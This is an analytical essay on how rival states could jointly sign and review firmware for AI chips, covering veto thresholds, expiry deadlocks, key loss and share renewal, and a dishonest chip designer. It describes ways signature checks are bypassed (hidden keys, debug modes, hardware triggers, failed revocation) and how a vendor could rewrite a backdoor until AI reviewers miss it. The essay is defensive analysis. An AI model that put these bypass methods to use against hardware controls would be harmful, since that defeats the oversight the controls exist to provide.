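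Four months later, outsiders still knew little about how this worked. In a letter to the venture, Markey (2026), a US senator, cited an estimate that TikTok's algorithms contained two billion lines of code. A Justice Department official had earlier said Oracle estimated that a review would take three years. Finishing in that time would mean checking about 1.8 million lines a day, so people could read only a tiny fraction and would need software to check the rest. In a separate letter to Oracle, Markey (2026) complained that the company had refused to explain its role to his staff, and asked whether the review was finished.

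In August 2026 the White House lifted its ban on TikTok on government devices. China Money Network's *TikTok Ban Lifted on US Government Devices Amid Ownership Shift* (2026) reports that the reason was the change of ownership, so the decision is not evidence that anyone had finished reviewing the code or found it safe.

### Can reviewers find a flaw that somebody hid?

The Justice Department official also doubted that any review could show that TikTok's features would serve only harmless purposes. This is a serious problem for a recommendation algorithm, because nobody can define the correct list of videos. Firmware that records training runs has a narrower job, so reviewers can test it by running a known amount of work on a chip and checking the record. However, hidden code might produce accurate records until it receives a secret signal.

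Deliberate flaws can also look like ordinary mistakes. In 2019 Huawei repaired some serious flaws that the Banbury inspectors had found, but the repair added a command that switched off other protections. The HCSEC Oversight Board blamed poor engineering, though a spy might have asked for the same change. The British agency did not believe that the Chinese government was behind the defects, and Gilmore (2020), in *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, called the security problems typical of the whole industry. Co-signers can refuse to sign until the vendor removes the command, without having to settle the question of motive.

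The back door in XZ Utils, a free compression program used on many Linux systems, was certainly deliberate. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing useful work and became one of the project's maintainers. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version that could let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on some Linux servers. Jia Tan disguised the hostile code as test data in the project's public files. The script that activated it was only in the release packages Jia Tan prepared, not in the public source code that reviewers would normally read.

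Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the back door five weeks later because remote logins were taking about half a second too long, not because he was reviewing the code. A reproducible build could have helped, but only if it started from the right files. Building from the public source code would have produced a clean program that didn't match the released one, while building from the release package would have reproduced the back door exactly. Freund also had the advantage of running the program on an ordinary computer with good measuring tools, so approvers should insist on testing firmware on real chips as well as reading it.

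AI makes reading a full update much less work. In 2026 a model found a weakness in the HAWK signature scheme that expert reviewers had missed, and AI-assisted searches contributed to a surge in security patches that year. A state with a capable model could use it to read every line of each quarterly update, which human reviewers might not manage.

But HAWK's designers had not hidden the weakness. A hostile vendor can run the available models on its own back door and keep rewriting it until none of them detects it. States could make this harder by using private models or methods that the vendor cannot test against. They should also search separately at first. If five states each have an independent 50% chance of finding a hidden flaw, there is a 97% chance that at least one will find it. If all five use the same model in the same way, the chance may be little better than 50%.

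A single state can block the firmware only if approval must be unanimous. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three states have to refuse, and the chance that at least three find the flaw independently is only 50%, the same as with a single reviewer. A state that finds the flaw therefore has to convince others, ideally by demonstrating it on a chip.

### Showing a rival where to attack

The best argument against opening firmware to rivals is that a state that finds a flaw might keep quiet, sign the firmware and use the flaw later against its rival's data centres. The inspections at Banbury offer some support for this. Inspectors normally reported flaws to the British agency, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, but in rare cases of national importance they could delay giving Huawei the details, as they did in 2019. They did this to protect British networks first, but it shows that reviewers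 can control when a vendor learns about a flaw in its own product.

Britain also had a strong reason to get the flaws repaired, because its own networks used the equipment. Two rivals running the same firmware would have a similar reason, though it would be weaker if one side had far more of the chips or could protect its own chips another way. A treaty could require reviewers to report every flaw they found, but nobody could prove that a state had found one and said nothing.

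Keeping the source code secret gives limited protection, because attackers can study the finished firmware, and AI makes this easier. Secrecy still slows them down, though, and the vendor has commercial designs to protect. At Banbury, both the British government and Huawei approved the building's security, and Huawei accepted it as a place to hold all its source code. Rivals could set up a similar building, where each would bring its own computers to rebuild the firmware and leave them there afterwards. This would prevent reviewers from taking a copy of the code home, but they could still remember flaws they had seen in it.

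The objection is much stronger for a GPU's complete firmware than for a small guarantee processor like flexHEG's. Baker and colleagues call for thoroughly examined, open-source designs for secure boot and related features. If the design is public from the start, a rival gains no special access by reviewing it, and outside researchers can look for flaws that a government might prefer to keep secret.

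## Who can block an update, and what deadlock costs

A state that distrusts an update can refuse to sign it, and under a unanimous rule its refusal stops the update everywhere. A state can also use this veto to delay an urgent repair or gain leverage in an unrelated dispute, and if it loses its key, it blocks every update by accident. The states would have to choose n, the number of approvers, and k, the number who must sign, so that harmful updates are blocked and necessary ones are approved.

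### Choosing k and n

Suppose each of three approvers is unable to sign 5% of the time, perhaps because of a government crisis or a broken hardware security module (HSM). Suppose also an attacker has a 5% chance of gaining control of any one approver's key. If these events are independent, all three approvers can sign 85.7% of the time (0.95³). Exactly two can sign 13.5% of the time (3 × 0.95² × 0.05), so a 2-of-3 rule works 99.3% of the time. Swapping 5% and 95% in these calculations gives the chance that an attacker can forge an approval under each rule.

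The last two columns of the table show the case where the approvers are not all independent. In this case, two of the three approvers, or three of the five, are close allies who always sign or refuse together, and whoever controls one ally controls the others.

| Rule | Can sign | Forgery succeeds | Can sign, with allies | Forgery succeeds, with allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 85.7% | 0.01% | 90.3% | 0.25% |
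| 2 of 3 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 95% | 5% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 95% | 5% |
| 4 of 5 | 97.7% | 0.003% | 94.8% | 0.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 77.4% | 0.00003% | 85.7% | 0.01% |

A 3-of-5 rule looks excellent when the approvers are independent. If three of the five are allies, the rule is no better than a single signer, because the allies can approve anything together and the other two can approve nothing without at least one of them. A 4-of-5 rule is much safer, since the allies need one outsider. The states should require more approvals than the largest alliance has approvers, and reconsider the number when alliances change.

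The 5% figures are invented, and they overstate the effect of accidental absences, since an approver that is unavailable for 18 days a year will usually sign a little late. Deliberate refusals are more serious because they aren't random. A state is most likely to refuse an update that would harm its interests, which is often when the others want the update most.

### How many votes make a veto

If states have different numbers of votes, a state can block an update when the others don't have enough votes to pass it. An update needs k of the n votes, so a state with v votes has a veto when n − v is less than k, or equivalently, when v is at least n − k + 1.

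Aarne and Petrie say a state needs "at least n-k votes" to block an update, which is one too few. Under a 3-of-5 rule, their formula would give a veto to a state with two votes, but the other three votes are enough to pass the update. Under unanimity, it would give a veto even to a state with no votes.

One vote could matter a great deal in a negotiation. Suppose Washington and Beijing have three votes each, and a European bloc and a bloc of smaller states have two each. If an update needs eight of the ten votes, three votes can block it, so Washington and Beijing can each do so alone, but neither bloc can. If it needs seven, blocking it takes four votes. A Beijing negotiator who relied on the printed formula would accept the 7-of-10 rule, believing that three votes protected China, and the other three approvers could then outvote it.

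Major states would demand a veto because signed firmware can do almost anything to their chips, including slow them down, and Aarne and Petrie see no clear way to guarantee that the rules stay neutral. When the approvers fall into two hostile camps, any rule that stops each camp from passing an update alone also gives each camp a veto. If an update needs k of n votes and one camp has at most k − 1, the other has at least n − k + 1, which is enough to block it.

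Aarne and Petrie suggest that letting a large majority overrule one state could guard against a concentration of power, and that states might accept this if they were unsure which of them would be outvoted. States of similar strength seem more likely to accept it than the United States and China, which can each guess fairly well whom the others would want to restrain.

### Expiry as a bargaining tool

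A veto is more powerful when firmware expires. If a version expires after three months and the approvers can't agree on the next one, every device locks. An approver could demand concessions on trade or territory in return for a signature. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which an approver has secretly found a way to bypass the controls on its own chips. It could then refuse every update, and its rivals' chips would stop while its own kept working.

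They would therefore let some fraction of the approvers extend the life of the current version. If one signature is enough, no single approver can threaten a shutdown, but cheating becomes easy. Suppose all three approvers sign a stricter version 8, but one of them secretly extends version 7 for a few of its own data centres. The devices there cannot detect that version 8 exists, so they keep working under the old rules.

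If an extension needs a majority, two of the three approvers would have to cheat in this way. But two could also refuse together and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this, because a group of states could use the threat to insist on more safety or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits.

Attestation would not expose the old version on chips that their owner had reported lost, so Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a flexHEG guarantee processor. The processor would add a serial number or time stamp to everything it signed and keep a record. It would not sign two versions, or a version and an extension, with conflicting dates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

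For the serial numbers to work, the other states would have to be sure that the key existed only inside a device that enforced the numbering, because a state with a second copy could sign the secret extension on an ordinary computer. They would have to watch the key being created, and a state could no longer keep private backups of it.

### A deadlock among three approvers

In a hypothetical scheme, the United States, China and a European bloc must all sign new firmware, and version 7 expires on 30 June. In April, the United States proposes version 8, which fixes a security flaw and lowers the cap on training runs. The European bloc agrees. China, which is trying to catch up with larger American models, refuses because of the cap.

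Suppose also that American companies have 5 million of the devices, and China and Europe have 1 million each. If an hour's use of a device is worth $2, a shutdown costs the American owners $240 million a day and the Chinese and European owners $48 million each.

If an extension needs all three signatures, Beijing can block it too. All three parties have an equal vote, but the one that owns the most chips has the most to lose from a deadlock. A week's shutdown would cost the United States about $1.7 billion and China $336 million, so Beijing can probably hold out longer, and Washington might well drop the cap in the last days of June.

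If any one approver can extend version 7, Beijing extends it and nothing stops, but the lower cap never takes effect and the security flaw stays open.

If an extension needs two signatures, Washington and Europe can keep every device running without Beijing, which removes Beijing's threat. They could also threaten to let version 7 expire unless Beijing accepts the cap. But letting it expire would cost them $288 million a day and China only $48 million, so Beijing might not believe them. The most likely result is three more months of version 7 with the old cap.

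In all three cases, the states would do better to put the repair and the cap in separate updates. Beijing has good reason to sign the repair, since its own devices have the same flaw. Washington might prefer to combine the two, because Beijing's need for the repair would put pressure on it to accept the cap. A treaty could require updates with security repairs to contain nothing else, though the states would sometimes disagree about what counts as a repair.

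### Living with the veto

A shutdown would be less frightening if expired devices could still do useful work. Aarne and Petrie propose a baseline ruleset, a permanent and more restrictive set of rules that a device returns to when its firmware expires. It would allow any computation below a certain scale, and no later update could remove that permission, so they compare it to a bill of rights. States might then worry less about being outvoted, since a state that disliked a new rule could let its firmware expire and use the baseline. The separate procedure for extensions might also become unnecessary.

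The flexHEG reports warn that a baseline would be very hard to build into early devices. Petrie and Aarne add that its level is difficult to choose, because a baseline that allows too much leaves the updates little to govern, while one that allows too little hardly differs from a shutdown. Nobody could repair a flaw in it without the owners' cooperation. A major state would also be unlikely to accept the baseline for long if it ruled out frontier AI research.

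Aarne and Petrie also make a case for accepting the veto. Because advanced AI could affect everyone, perhaps fatally, they think it could be reasonable to require every major power's consent before development continues. The veto would be easier to accept if it covered only chips used for research and development. Chips that run finished models for hospitals and businesses could fall back on a baseline that prevented research but let those models keep running.

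This argument assumes that a halt is the safe outcome when states disagree. That is plausible if they disagree about whether to train a dangerous model, but much less plausible if they disagree about a security fix, because refusing to sign it leaves everyone exposed.

Another option is a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive. Owners could keep their current firmware indefinitely and would install a new version only if it allowed them to do more. A deadlock would then leave the current rules in place. Aarne and Petrie imagine states starting with very strict rules after a serious AI accident and adding exceptions as they learned more. But nobody could force an owner to install a fix, and better algorithms might eventually make even the small permitted computations dangerous.

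### What a late repair costs

Deadlock over security repairs has become more harmful because people are finding flaws much faster. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published software vulnerabilities in 2026 by 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searches.

Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). It fixed another 1,093 in November, compared with an average of around 100 a month a year earlier, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). Each co-signing government would need about nine full-time staff to spend an hour on each of October's fixes, or about 70 to spend a day on each. A small guarantee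 processor should have far fewer flaws than Windows and Office, especially if its firmware is kept short.

VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, and only one of Microsoft's October flaws was already being exploited when the repair came out. When attackers do exploit a flaw, they are often quick. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) tracked 332 exploited flaws and found that attackers had used 36% of them within a day of publication, 63% within a week and 85% within 30 days. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

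VulnCheck's own figures show a longer delay, with a median of 80 days between publication and exploitation in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. The companies watch different systems, which may explain some of the gap. Baines (2026) also reports, in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, that VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a medical records program, and attackers began using five new flaws within 24 hours of their registration in November.

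These figures allow a rough estimate of the risk from delay. Suppose researchers publish 50 firmware flaws a year and attackers use 1.4% of them, or 0.7 a year. Given CrowdSec's timings, attackers would use an unrepaired flaw about once every four years if repairs waited one day for signatures, and about once every 20 months if they waited 30 days. If the states signed only at fixed quarterly meetings, a repair would wait 45 days on average.

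The estimate could be too high or too low. A guarantee processor inside a sealed enclosure is harder to reach than an internet server, but governments would be the most interested in attacking it, and they have more money and patience than most criminals. The approvers could keep a flaw secret until the repair was ready. They would then mainly have to worry about one another exploiting it, and about an outsider finding it independently, which AI has made more likely.

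### A faster route for emergencies

Cornelißen reports that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, gives federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. Five governments could hardly read, rebuild, test and sign new firmware that quickly unless they had agreed on a procedure in advance. They also couldn't sign fixes ahead of time, as ICANN could with nine months' worth of internet keys during the pandemic, because each fix has to be written first.

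Petrie and Aarne propose varying the number of signatures with the kind of update. Three approvers could then require all three signatures for ordinary firmware but only two for an emergency repair. However, the chip can't distinguish a repair from an attack. If it accepted any program labelled an emergency repair, two hostile approvers could use that label to get around the unanimous rule, which would then protect nobody. With the figures used earlier, the chance of forgery would rise from 0.01% to 0.7%, or to 5% if two of the approvers were allies.

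The emergency route must therefore be more limited than an ordinary update. One way is to build switches into the firmware that everyone has signed. Two of the three approvers could use each switch to turn off one non-essential function, such as a remote diagnostic tool. If someone found a flaw in that tool, the approvers could turn it off within hours and leave the full repair for later. The chip would only have to read a short signed message naming the switch. This would not help with a flaw in an essential function, such as the signature check.

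Two approvers could still misuse a switch. They might turn off a function that their rival's data centres need, then declare a new emergency each time the last one ended. The firmware could limit the damage by ending each emergency after 14 days unless all three approvers had signed a repair, and by allowing only a few emergencies a year. It should also prevent emergency messages from changing the table of approvers or raising the rollback counter. Otherwise a temporary measure could permanently remove a state's vote or prevent a return to the previous firmware.

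Some flaws will need new code at once. For these, the states could keep the unanimity rule but agree to work faster, with reviewers on call in each capital and a promise to sign or give reasons within 72 hours. A state could break that promise, but the others would at least know that it had refused and any reason it gave.

### An election nobody could count

An approver can also block everything by accident. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an online election for seven posts. Its voting system, Helios, encrypted the votes so that counting them required three trustees' keys together. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his key. *When your security is too secure* reproduces the notice in which the association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said that nobody could obtain the result.

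The members had to repeat a month of voting, according to heise online's *WTF*. The association had required all three keys so that no two trustees could collude to decide the outcome or read individual votes. Slashdot reported that it then decided to require only two of the three. This protects against another lost key but lets two dishonest trustees collude.

Cryptographers presumably know more than most people about looking after keys, so governments should expect to make similar mistakes. If each of five approvers had a 1% chance of losing its key each year, the chance of at least one loss within ten years would be about 40%. Under a unanimous rule with fixed keys, one lost key would end all updates, and the chips would lock when their firmware expired. Under a 3-of-5 rule, updates would end only if three approvers lost their keys, and the chance of that within ten years would be under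 1%.

States that each hold a whole key can reduce the risk from losing one without giving up unanimity. A state could keep copies of its key in several places, or the table in the chip could list two keys for each approver and accept either key for that approver's one signature. The second key could stay in a vault until the first was lost. Each extra key or copy could also be stolen, but the state that made it would bear much of the responsibility for guarding it.

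### Renewing shares

A state that holds only a share of a joint key can't make itself a spare key in this way. But the other states may be able to replace its share, and all the states can renew their shares regularly. In 1995, Yung, Amir Herzberg, Stanisław Jarecki and Hugo Krawczyk published a method for renewing shares.

In the earlier example, the key was 11, and states A, B and C had the shares 16, 4 and 9, which lay on the line 11 + 5x modulo 17. To renew the shares, each state picks a random line that passes through zero and sends the others their points on it. Say the three lines add up to 10x. A adds 10 to its share, B adds 20 and C adds 30, which gives 9, 7 and 5 modulo 17. These lie on the line 11 + 15x, so the key is still 11 and the chips need no change.

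A thief who stole A's old share, 16, and later stole C's new one, 5, would calculate 10 × 16 + 8 × 5 = 200, which leaves a remainder of 13 instead of 11. To recover the key, the thief must steal enough shares between two renewals. If the states renewed the shares every three months, the thief couldn't combine one stolen this year with another stolen the next.

A group can also transfer the key to new members without assembling it. Suppose that A and C want to replace B with a new state, D:

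1. A multiplies its original share by its weight, 10 × 16, which leaves 7. C does the same with 8 × 9, which leaves 4. The two results add up to the key, 11.
2. A draws a new line starting at 7, such as 7 + 2x, and C draws one starting at 4, such as 4 + 9x.
3. Each sends the other states their points on its line. D is at position 4, so it gets 15 from A and 6 from C, the remainder of 40.
4. Each state adds up what it has. A now has 5, C has 10 and D has 4, and any two of them can sign.

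B didn't take part and gets no new share. If B had only lost its old share, the same procedure could give it a new one. But the procedure needs k members with working shares. Under a 3-of-3 rule, A and C could neither replace a lost share nor expel B, because their two shares together give them no information about the key.

### What an expelled member keeps

Renewing the shares protects much better against outside thieves than against members who plan to cheat. B's old share, 4, doesn't work with the new shares, but it still works with other old ones. If A secretly kept its original share, 16, A and B could together sign anything under the same public key. Nobody can prove that a government has deleted a number, so the remaining states would have to trust that fewer than k old shares survived.

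With a multi-signature, the states would expel B by sending the chips a new table of approvers. Chips that installed the update would reject B's signatures, but the rest, including any that B had hidden, would still accept them. If the factory had fixed the table permanently, the states could not remove B.

Under a unanimous rule, the other states cannot expel B unless B signs the change. A treaty could make an exception, for example by letting any four of five states expel the fifth. But four states could then expel one that vetoed an update and pass the update without it, so each state's veto depends on the rule for changing the list of approvers.

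If B were expelled, it would also keep its chips and what its reviewers had learned about the firmware, including any flaws they never reported. The chips would run until their firmware expired, or longer if B could extend the expiry date with its own signature. After that, B would have to install firmware written by its former partners or let the chips lock. This threat would discourage states from leaving, but it might also discourage them from joining.

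The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice, and a treaty on AI chips would probably need a similar clause. The departing state could receive a final version of the firmware that never expired and kept only the baseline rules. If the other members had to sign this version when the state left, they could refuse. If they signed it in advance and gave each member a copy, any member could install it secretly and escape every later update.

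## What the chip's designer can still do

All the rules for signing, reviewing and blocking firmware assume that a chip will refuse a file without the required signatures. Joint signing controls which files have those signatures, but whether the chip checks for them depends on circuits and a boot ROM that the designer created. Even if five states guarded their keys perfectly, the chip could also run firmware that none of them had seen.

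Nvidia designs its GPUs and other companies manufacture them. A dishonest manufacturer has to alter the chips, and inspectors can compare an altered chip with the design. A dishonest designer can put the alteration into the design, so this comparison would not reveal it. According to Baker and colleagues, security researchers often assume that the manufacturer is dishonest, and a dishonest designer poses further problems. Washington and Beijing would have to consider both possibilities.

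### Six ways around a signature check

The designer's simplest option is to make the boot ROM accept an extra key. The ROM still counts the five states' signatures as promised, but it also accepts firmware signed with only that key. The key might not look suspicious, because engineers use extra keys to test prototypes and repair returned chips, and sometimes forget to remove them.

A debug mode also has an innocent origin, since engineers developing a chip need to pause it, read its memory and load unsigned code. The factory should close this access before sale, but it may not close it fully, or a secret command may reopen it. BugsToday's *Secure Boot Can Be Bypassed From UEFI Shell* (2026) describes a similar weakness in ordinary computers. Some firmware contains a diagnostic tool that can change the computer's memory before Windows or Linux starts. The firmware should remove the tool from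 its start-up menu when secure boot is on, but some versions failed to remove duplicate entries.

The check itself may be faulty. AMD's processors accept updates to their microcode, which controls how they carry out each instruction. The processor needed a hash function to check an update, but AMD used a keyed code that works like one only while its key stays secret. The key was an example printed in a public American standard. Google researchers noticed this and crafted updates that the processors accepted as valid, including one that made the random-number instruction always return 4.

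If the factory burns a hash of the approvers' table into each chip's fuses, the manufacturer could instead burn a different hash into a few hundred chips meant for a particular customer. Those chips would still require five signatures, but all five keys would belong to the manufacturer, and a review of the design would not reveal the substitution.

Predictable randomness can expose the device key. In the toy Schnorr signature that states A and C computed with FROST, z = r + c·s, where z was 13 and c was 2. Anyone can learn z and c from the signature and the file. A designer who could predict that the nonce r would be 8 could subtract it from 13 and divide by 2, modulo 17, to get the private key s, which is 11. A chip that signs attestation reports with predictable nonces would expose its key even if several states had helped to create that key, because the chip chooses the nonces afterward.

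The designer can hide a function in the hardware. A few extra circuits could stay inactive until a particular number appeared, then switch off the signature check. If the trigger were a 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need almost 600 years to try them all.

### Ten cases

| Case | What went wrong | Would joint signing have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| MSI and Intel Boot Guard keys, 2023 | Thieves took private keys that computers trusted | Yes, they would have needed other holders' keys too |
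| PKfail, 2024 | Computer makers shipped machines that trusted a test key | No, the machines trusted the wrong key |
| AMD microcode, 2025 | The processor's check accepted forged updates | No, real signatures would also have fitted the forged file |
| Apple boot ROM, 2026 | A USB fault let attackers take control during start-up | No, the attack avoids the check |
| Old boot programs, 2026 | Microsoft had signed 11 programs with serious flaws | Only if another signer had found the flaws |
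| Diagnostic tool, 2026 | Firmware left a way to start a powerful tool | Only if another signer had noticed it |
| eMudhra keys, 2026 | Eight keys of one certificate company were no longer secret | Yes, if browsers had required a second company's signature |
| Keystone wallets, 2026 | A thief obtained the key that devices use to prove they are genuine | No, it was not a firmware-signing key |
| EDK II, 2026 | Widely used public code contained a flaw for 18 years | Only if another signer had found the flaw |
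| Crypto AG, 1970–2018 | The company's secret owners weakened its cipher machines | No, the designer was the adversary |

Joint signing would clearly have helped in the two cases where outsiders obtained a signing key. In *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, Matrosov and Pagani (2025) describe how a ransomware group took 1.5 terabytes of data from the computer maker MSI, including keys for Intel Boot Guard. Boot Guard checks the first firmware that a PC runs. The trusted key's hash is burned into each machine's fuses, so the machines stay vulnerable years after a leak. In March 2025 a researcher reported similar keys in a firmware update package from Clevo, a laptop maker.

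If those computers had required signatures from two independent companies, each leak would have exposed only one of the two keys needed. But ordinary care might have been enough. Matrosov and Pagani found private keys stored unencrypted or behind easily guessed passwords, and they recommend hardware security modules.

Eight keys belonging to eMudhra, a company that issues certificates vouching for websites, were compromised. The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026) reports that browser makers blocked the keys and that Chrome found no false certificates in the public logs. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked private keys for eight CA certificates* warns that billions of older devices and software installations may still be vulnerable. Because all eight keys belonged to one company, a rule requiring signatures from all of them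 would have been no safer than a rule requiring one.

In the PKfail case, several computer makers shipped products containing test keys from their firmware supplier, AMI, even though the keys had "DO NOT TRUST" in their names. The security company Binarly, where Matrosov and Pagani work, searched 80,000 firmware files from more than ten years and found test keys of this kind in 10% of them. The private half of one key was on the code-sharing site GitHub for about six months in 2023. Even if five governments had signed every official update, machines that trusted that key would still have accepted code from anyone who had downloaded it.

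Keystone's wallets, small devices that store cryptocurrency keys, attest that they are genuine with a secret key written at the factory. In October 2026 the company said that an attacker had obtained the key through its website. Counterfeit wallets could now pass the check, though Keystone has not reported any. Such a key can be written to each wallet only once, so Keystone will destroy 18,835 unsold devices, according to The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026). Giving every device its own key would have avoided most of this waste.

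Apple's flaw is in the boot ROM of chips used in older iPhones. Mascellino (2026), in *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*, reports that the security firm Paradigm Shift found a way to make the USB controller overwrite memory that the boot ROM was using. An attacker needs physical access and a small circuit board, and a state inspecting its rival's data centre should assume that the rival has both. Apple cannot fully correct the flaw with an update, so the affected chips will always have it.

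Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, is the closest case to what rival states fear. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought the company, and they arranged for many of its machines to use ciphers they could break. The Germans left in the 1990s, and the CIA kept its share until 2018. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the full story in 2020. Customers could choose and guard their own keys, but this didn't protect them because the weakness was in the machine. The Soviet Union and China were suspicious of the company's Western connections and never bought from it.

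The ten cases show that splitting keys helps when somebody steals or misuses one, but does little when the device trusts the wrong key or checks it badly. Because there are only ten and they were chosen, they cannot show how common each kind of failure is. Most of the failures seem to have been accidents. Crypto AG is the only one that was certainly deliberate, but it continued for decades before the public had proof, so other deliberate cases may still be secret.

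### Checking both the chip and the design

Baker and colleagues divide the problem of an untrusted designer into two checks. Inspectors must confirm that the finished chip matches the claimed design, and that the claimed design contains no back door. Both checks are necessary because a chip that matches its design also has any back door in that design, and a clean design gives no protection if the factory made something else.

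For the first check, inspectors would take apart a random sample of chips. They would remove one layer at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope, work out the circuit from the pictures and compare it with the design. Chip companies already use these methods to study failures and settle patent disputes. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so working through them one by one would be slow. Inspectors could save time by using 100 copies of the chip, each stripped to a different layer, or by scanning only the part that handles security.

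They could also rerun the software that turned the designers' code into a physical layout, then compare the results. But a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores at once. The software also may not produce the same layout twice, a difficulty that inspectors of Huawei's firmware also had. Baker and colleagues list automatically comparing a scanned chip with its design code as an unsolved research problem.

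The second check is harder, because reviewers have to understand what the circuits do. A hidden function can look like an ordinary mistake or an unused feature, just as malicious source code can. The designer would also have to disclose valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure may do less harm than it seems, since thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs.

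A dishonest designer could also understate how fast a chip is. Suppose inspectors estimate a data centre's total work from the chips' published speed. If the chips can secretly run twice as fast, the owner could finish the declared work in half the time and use the rest for something else. Inspectors could detect this by comparing new chips with known ones or by studying the circuits.

Consumer graphics cards are a partial example. Nvidia limits its GeForce cards to half speed on some AI calculations and lists the lower speed in its published specifications. In October 2026, hobbyists used a firmware exploit to remove the limit from three generations of cards. The RTX 4090's peak rate doubled, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked*, though real workloads sped up much less and chatbots ran at about the same speed. Nvidia had not hidden the limit, but an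 inspector who relied on the published figure would have underestimated what a modified card could do.

### Revoking a key that the chip still trusts

Baker and colleagues rely on key revocation, which tells devices to stop trusting a key, to prevent a designer from abusing its authority to sign firmware. They say revocation might also let a chosen verifier take over the vendor's power to approve firmware. They find it reassuring that revocation is already common in cryptographic systems.

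Revoking a key protects well against a thief who steals it from an honest designer, but poorly against a dishonest designer. The chip has to receive, store and obey the revocation, and the designer decides how it does all three. A designer that had hidden a second key could let the states revoke the first and keep using the second. Inspectors could test whether the chip refuses a file signed with the revoked key. That would catch an honest mistake, but a chip designed to cheat could pass the test and accept the same file later, after a secret signal. Transferring the vendor's power to one verifier would also give that state the sole control that joint signing is meant to prevent.

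Revocation often fails even when everyone is honest. In July 2024 Microsoft published a list of boot programs that computers should no longer trust. According to Matrosov and Pagani, the industry body that maintained the shared list didn't add the new entries, so for about six months many machines outside Microsoft's system kept accepting programs with a publicly known flaw.

In July 2026, *Eleven Vulnerable UEFI Shims Enable Secure Boot Bypass* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that 11 forgotten programs signed by Microsoft could get past secure boot on almost any machine. The programs are shims, which start a computer and hand over to another system such as Linux. Their flaws were about ten years old, according to ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot*. Three months later, The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations*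 (2026) described attackers using other unrevoked programs against diplomatic networks in Central Asia. The Windows machines had their security updates but not the revocations.

Baker and colleagues want inspectors to examine the hardware as well as relying on revocation. But states can rely on revocation only after they have established that the chip obeys it, and by then they have solved most of the untrusted-designer problem. If they find that it doesn't, they may have to replace the chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

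### Publishing the design and proving the check

Open-source roots of trust, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, let every state study the part of the chip that checks firmware. Aarne and Petrie think that governments could adopt such projects directly and greatly increase their funding. Rivals could also demand a reason for every design choice, which would make it harder to pass off a deliberate weakness as a matter of taste.

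Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a flaw. In December 2026 Google and Anthropic announced that their AI models had independently found a critical flaw in EDK II, open-source code that many manufacturers use to start their computers. The flaw could defeat secure boot and was 18 years old (The Hacker News, *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw*, 2026). Reyes (2026), in *AI found 18-year-old EDK II flaw that can bypass Secure Boot*, places it in the code for starting a computer over a network and reports that a repair existed but had not yet reached every manufacturer's firmware. Since both companies' models found what human readers had missed, openness now offers much more protection than it did, at least against accidental flaws.

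The designer could also use an open design as a decoy, by putting a genuine OpenTitan circuit on the chip and connecting it to nothing important while a secret circuit controls what the chip runs. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors would have to confirm that the root of trust controls the rest of the chip. To do this, inspectors would need to trace the connections in a scanned chip as well as read the published code.

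A small signature checker would give reviewers less to read, and mathematicians could also prove that it works, which is called formal verification. Unlike a test, which tries only some files and signatures, a proof covers all of them. For joint signing, the statement to prove might be that the checker accepts a file only if at least k different approvers in its table have signed the file's hash. Researchers have already verified much larger programs, including seL4, the core of an operating system, for which they published a proof in 2009. The work is laborious, but Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the labor involved.

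The proof holds only if its assumptions do. AMD's checker could have been free of programming errors and still accepted forgeries, because the fault was using a keyed code as a hash function. Even a perfect signature check would not have stopped the attack on Apple's chips, which came through the USB controller. A useful proof must therefore cover everything that can write to the checker's memory. It must also assume that the physical circuits behave like the mathematical model. A voltage disturbance or an extra component can break that assumption, so inspectors would still need microscopes.

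### Looking for the keys in finished chips

Approvers could check that sampled chips contain the right keys. PKfail suggests that such checks work well against carelessness. When Binarly disclosed PKfail in 2024, it offered a free test, and people uploaded 13,125 firmware files, of which 1,380 contained untrusted keys. By October 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had seen almost no new cases that year. A computer maker could have found the mistake sooner by reading the key's name.

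It works less well against deception. If inspectors query a chip for its key hash, a chip built to deceive them can return the approved one. If they give it firmware with all five signatures, they learn that it accepts the approvers' keys, but not whether it also accepts others. There are far too many possible keys to test them all.

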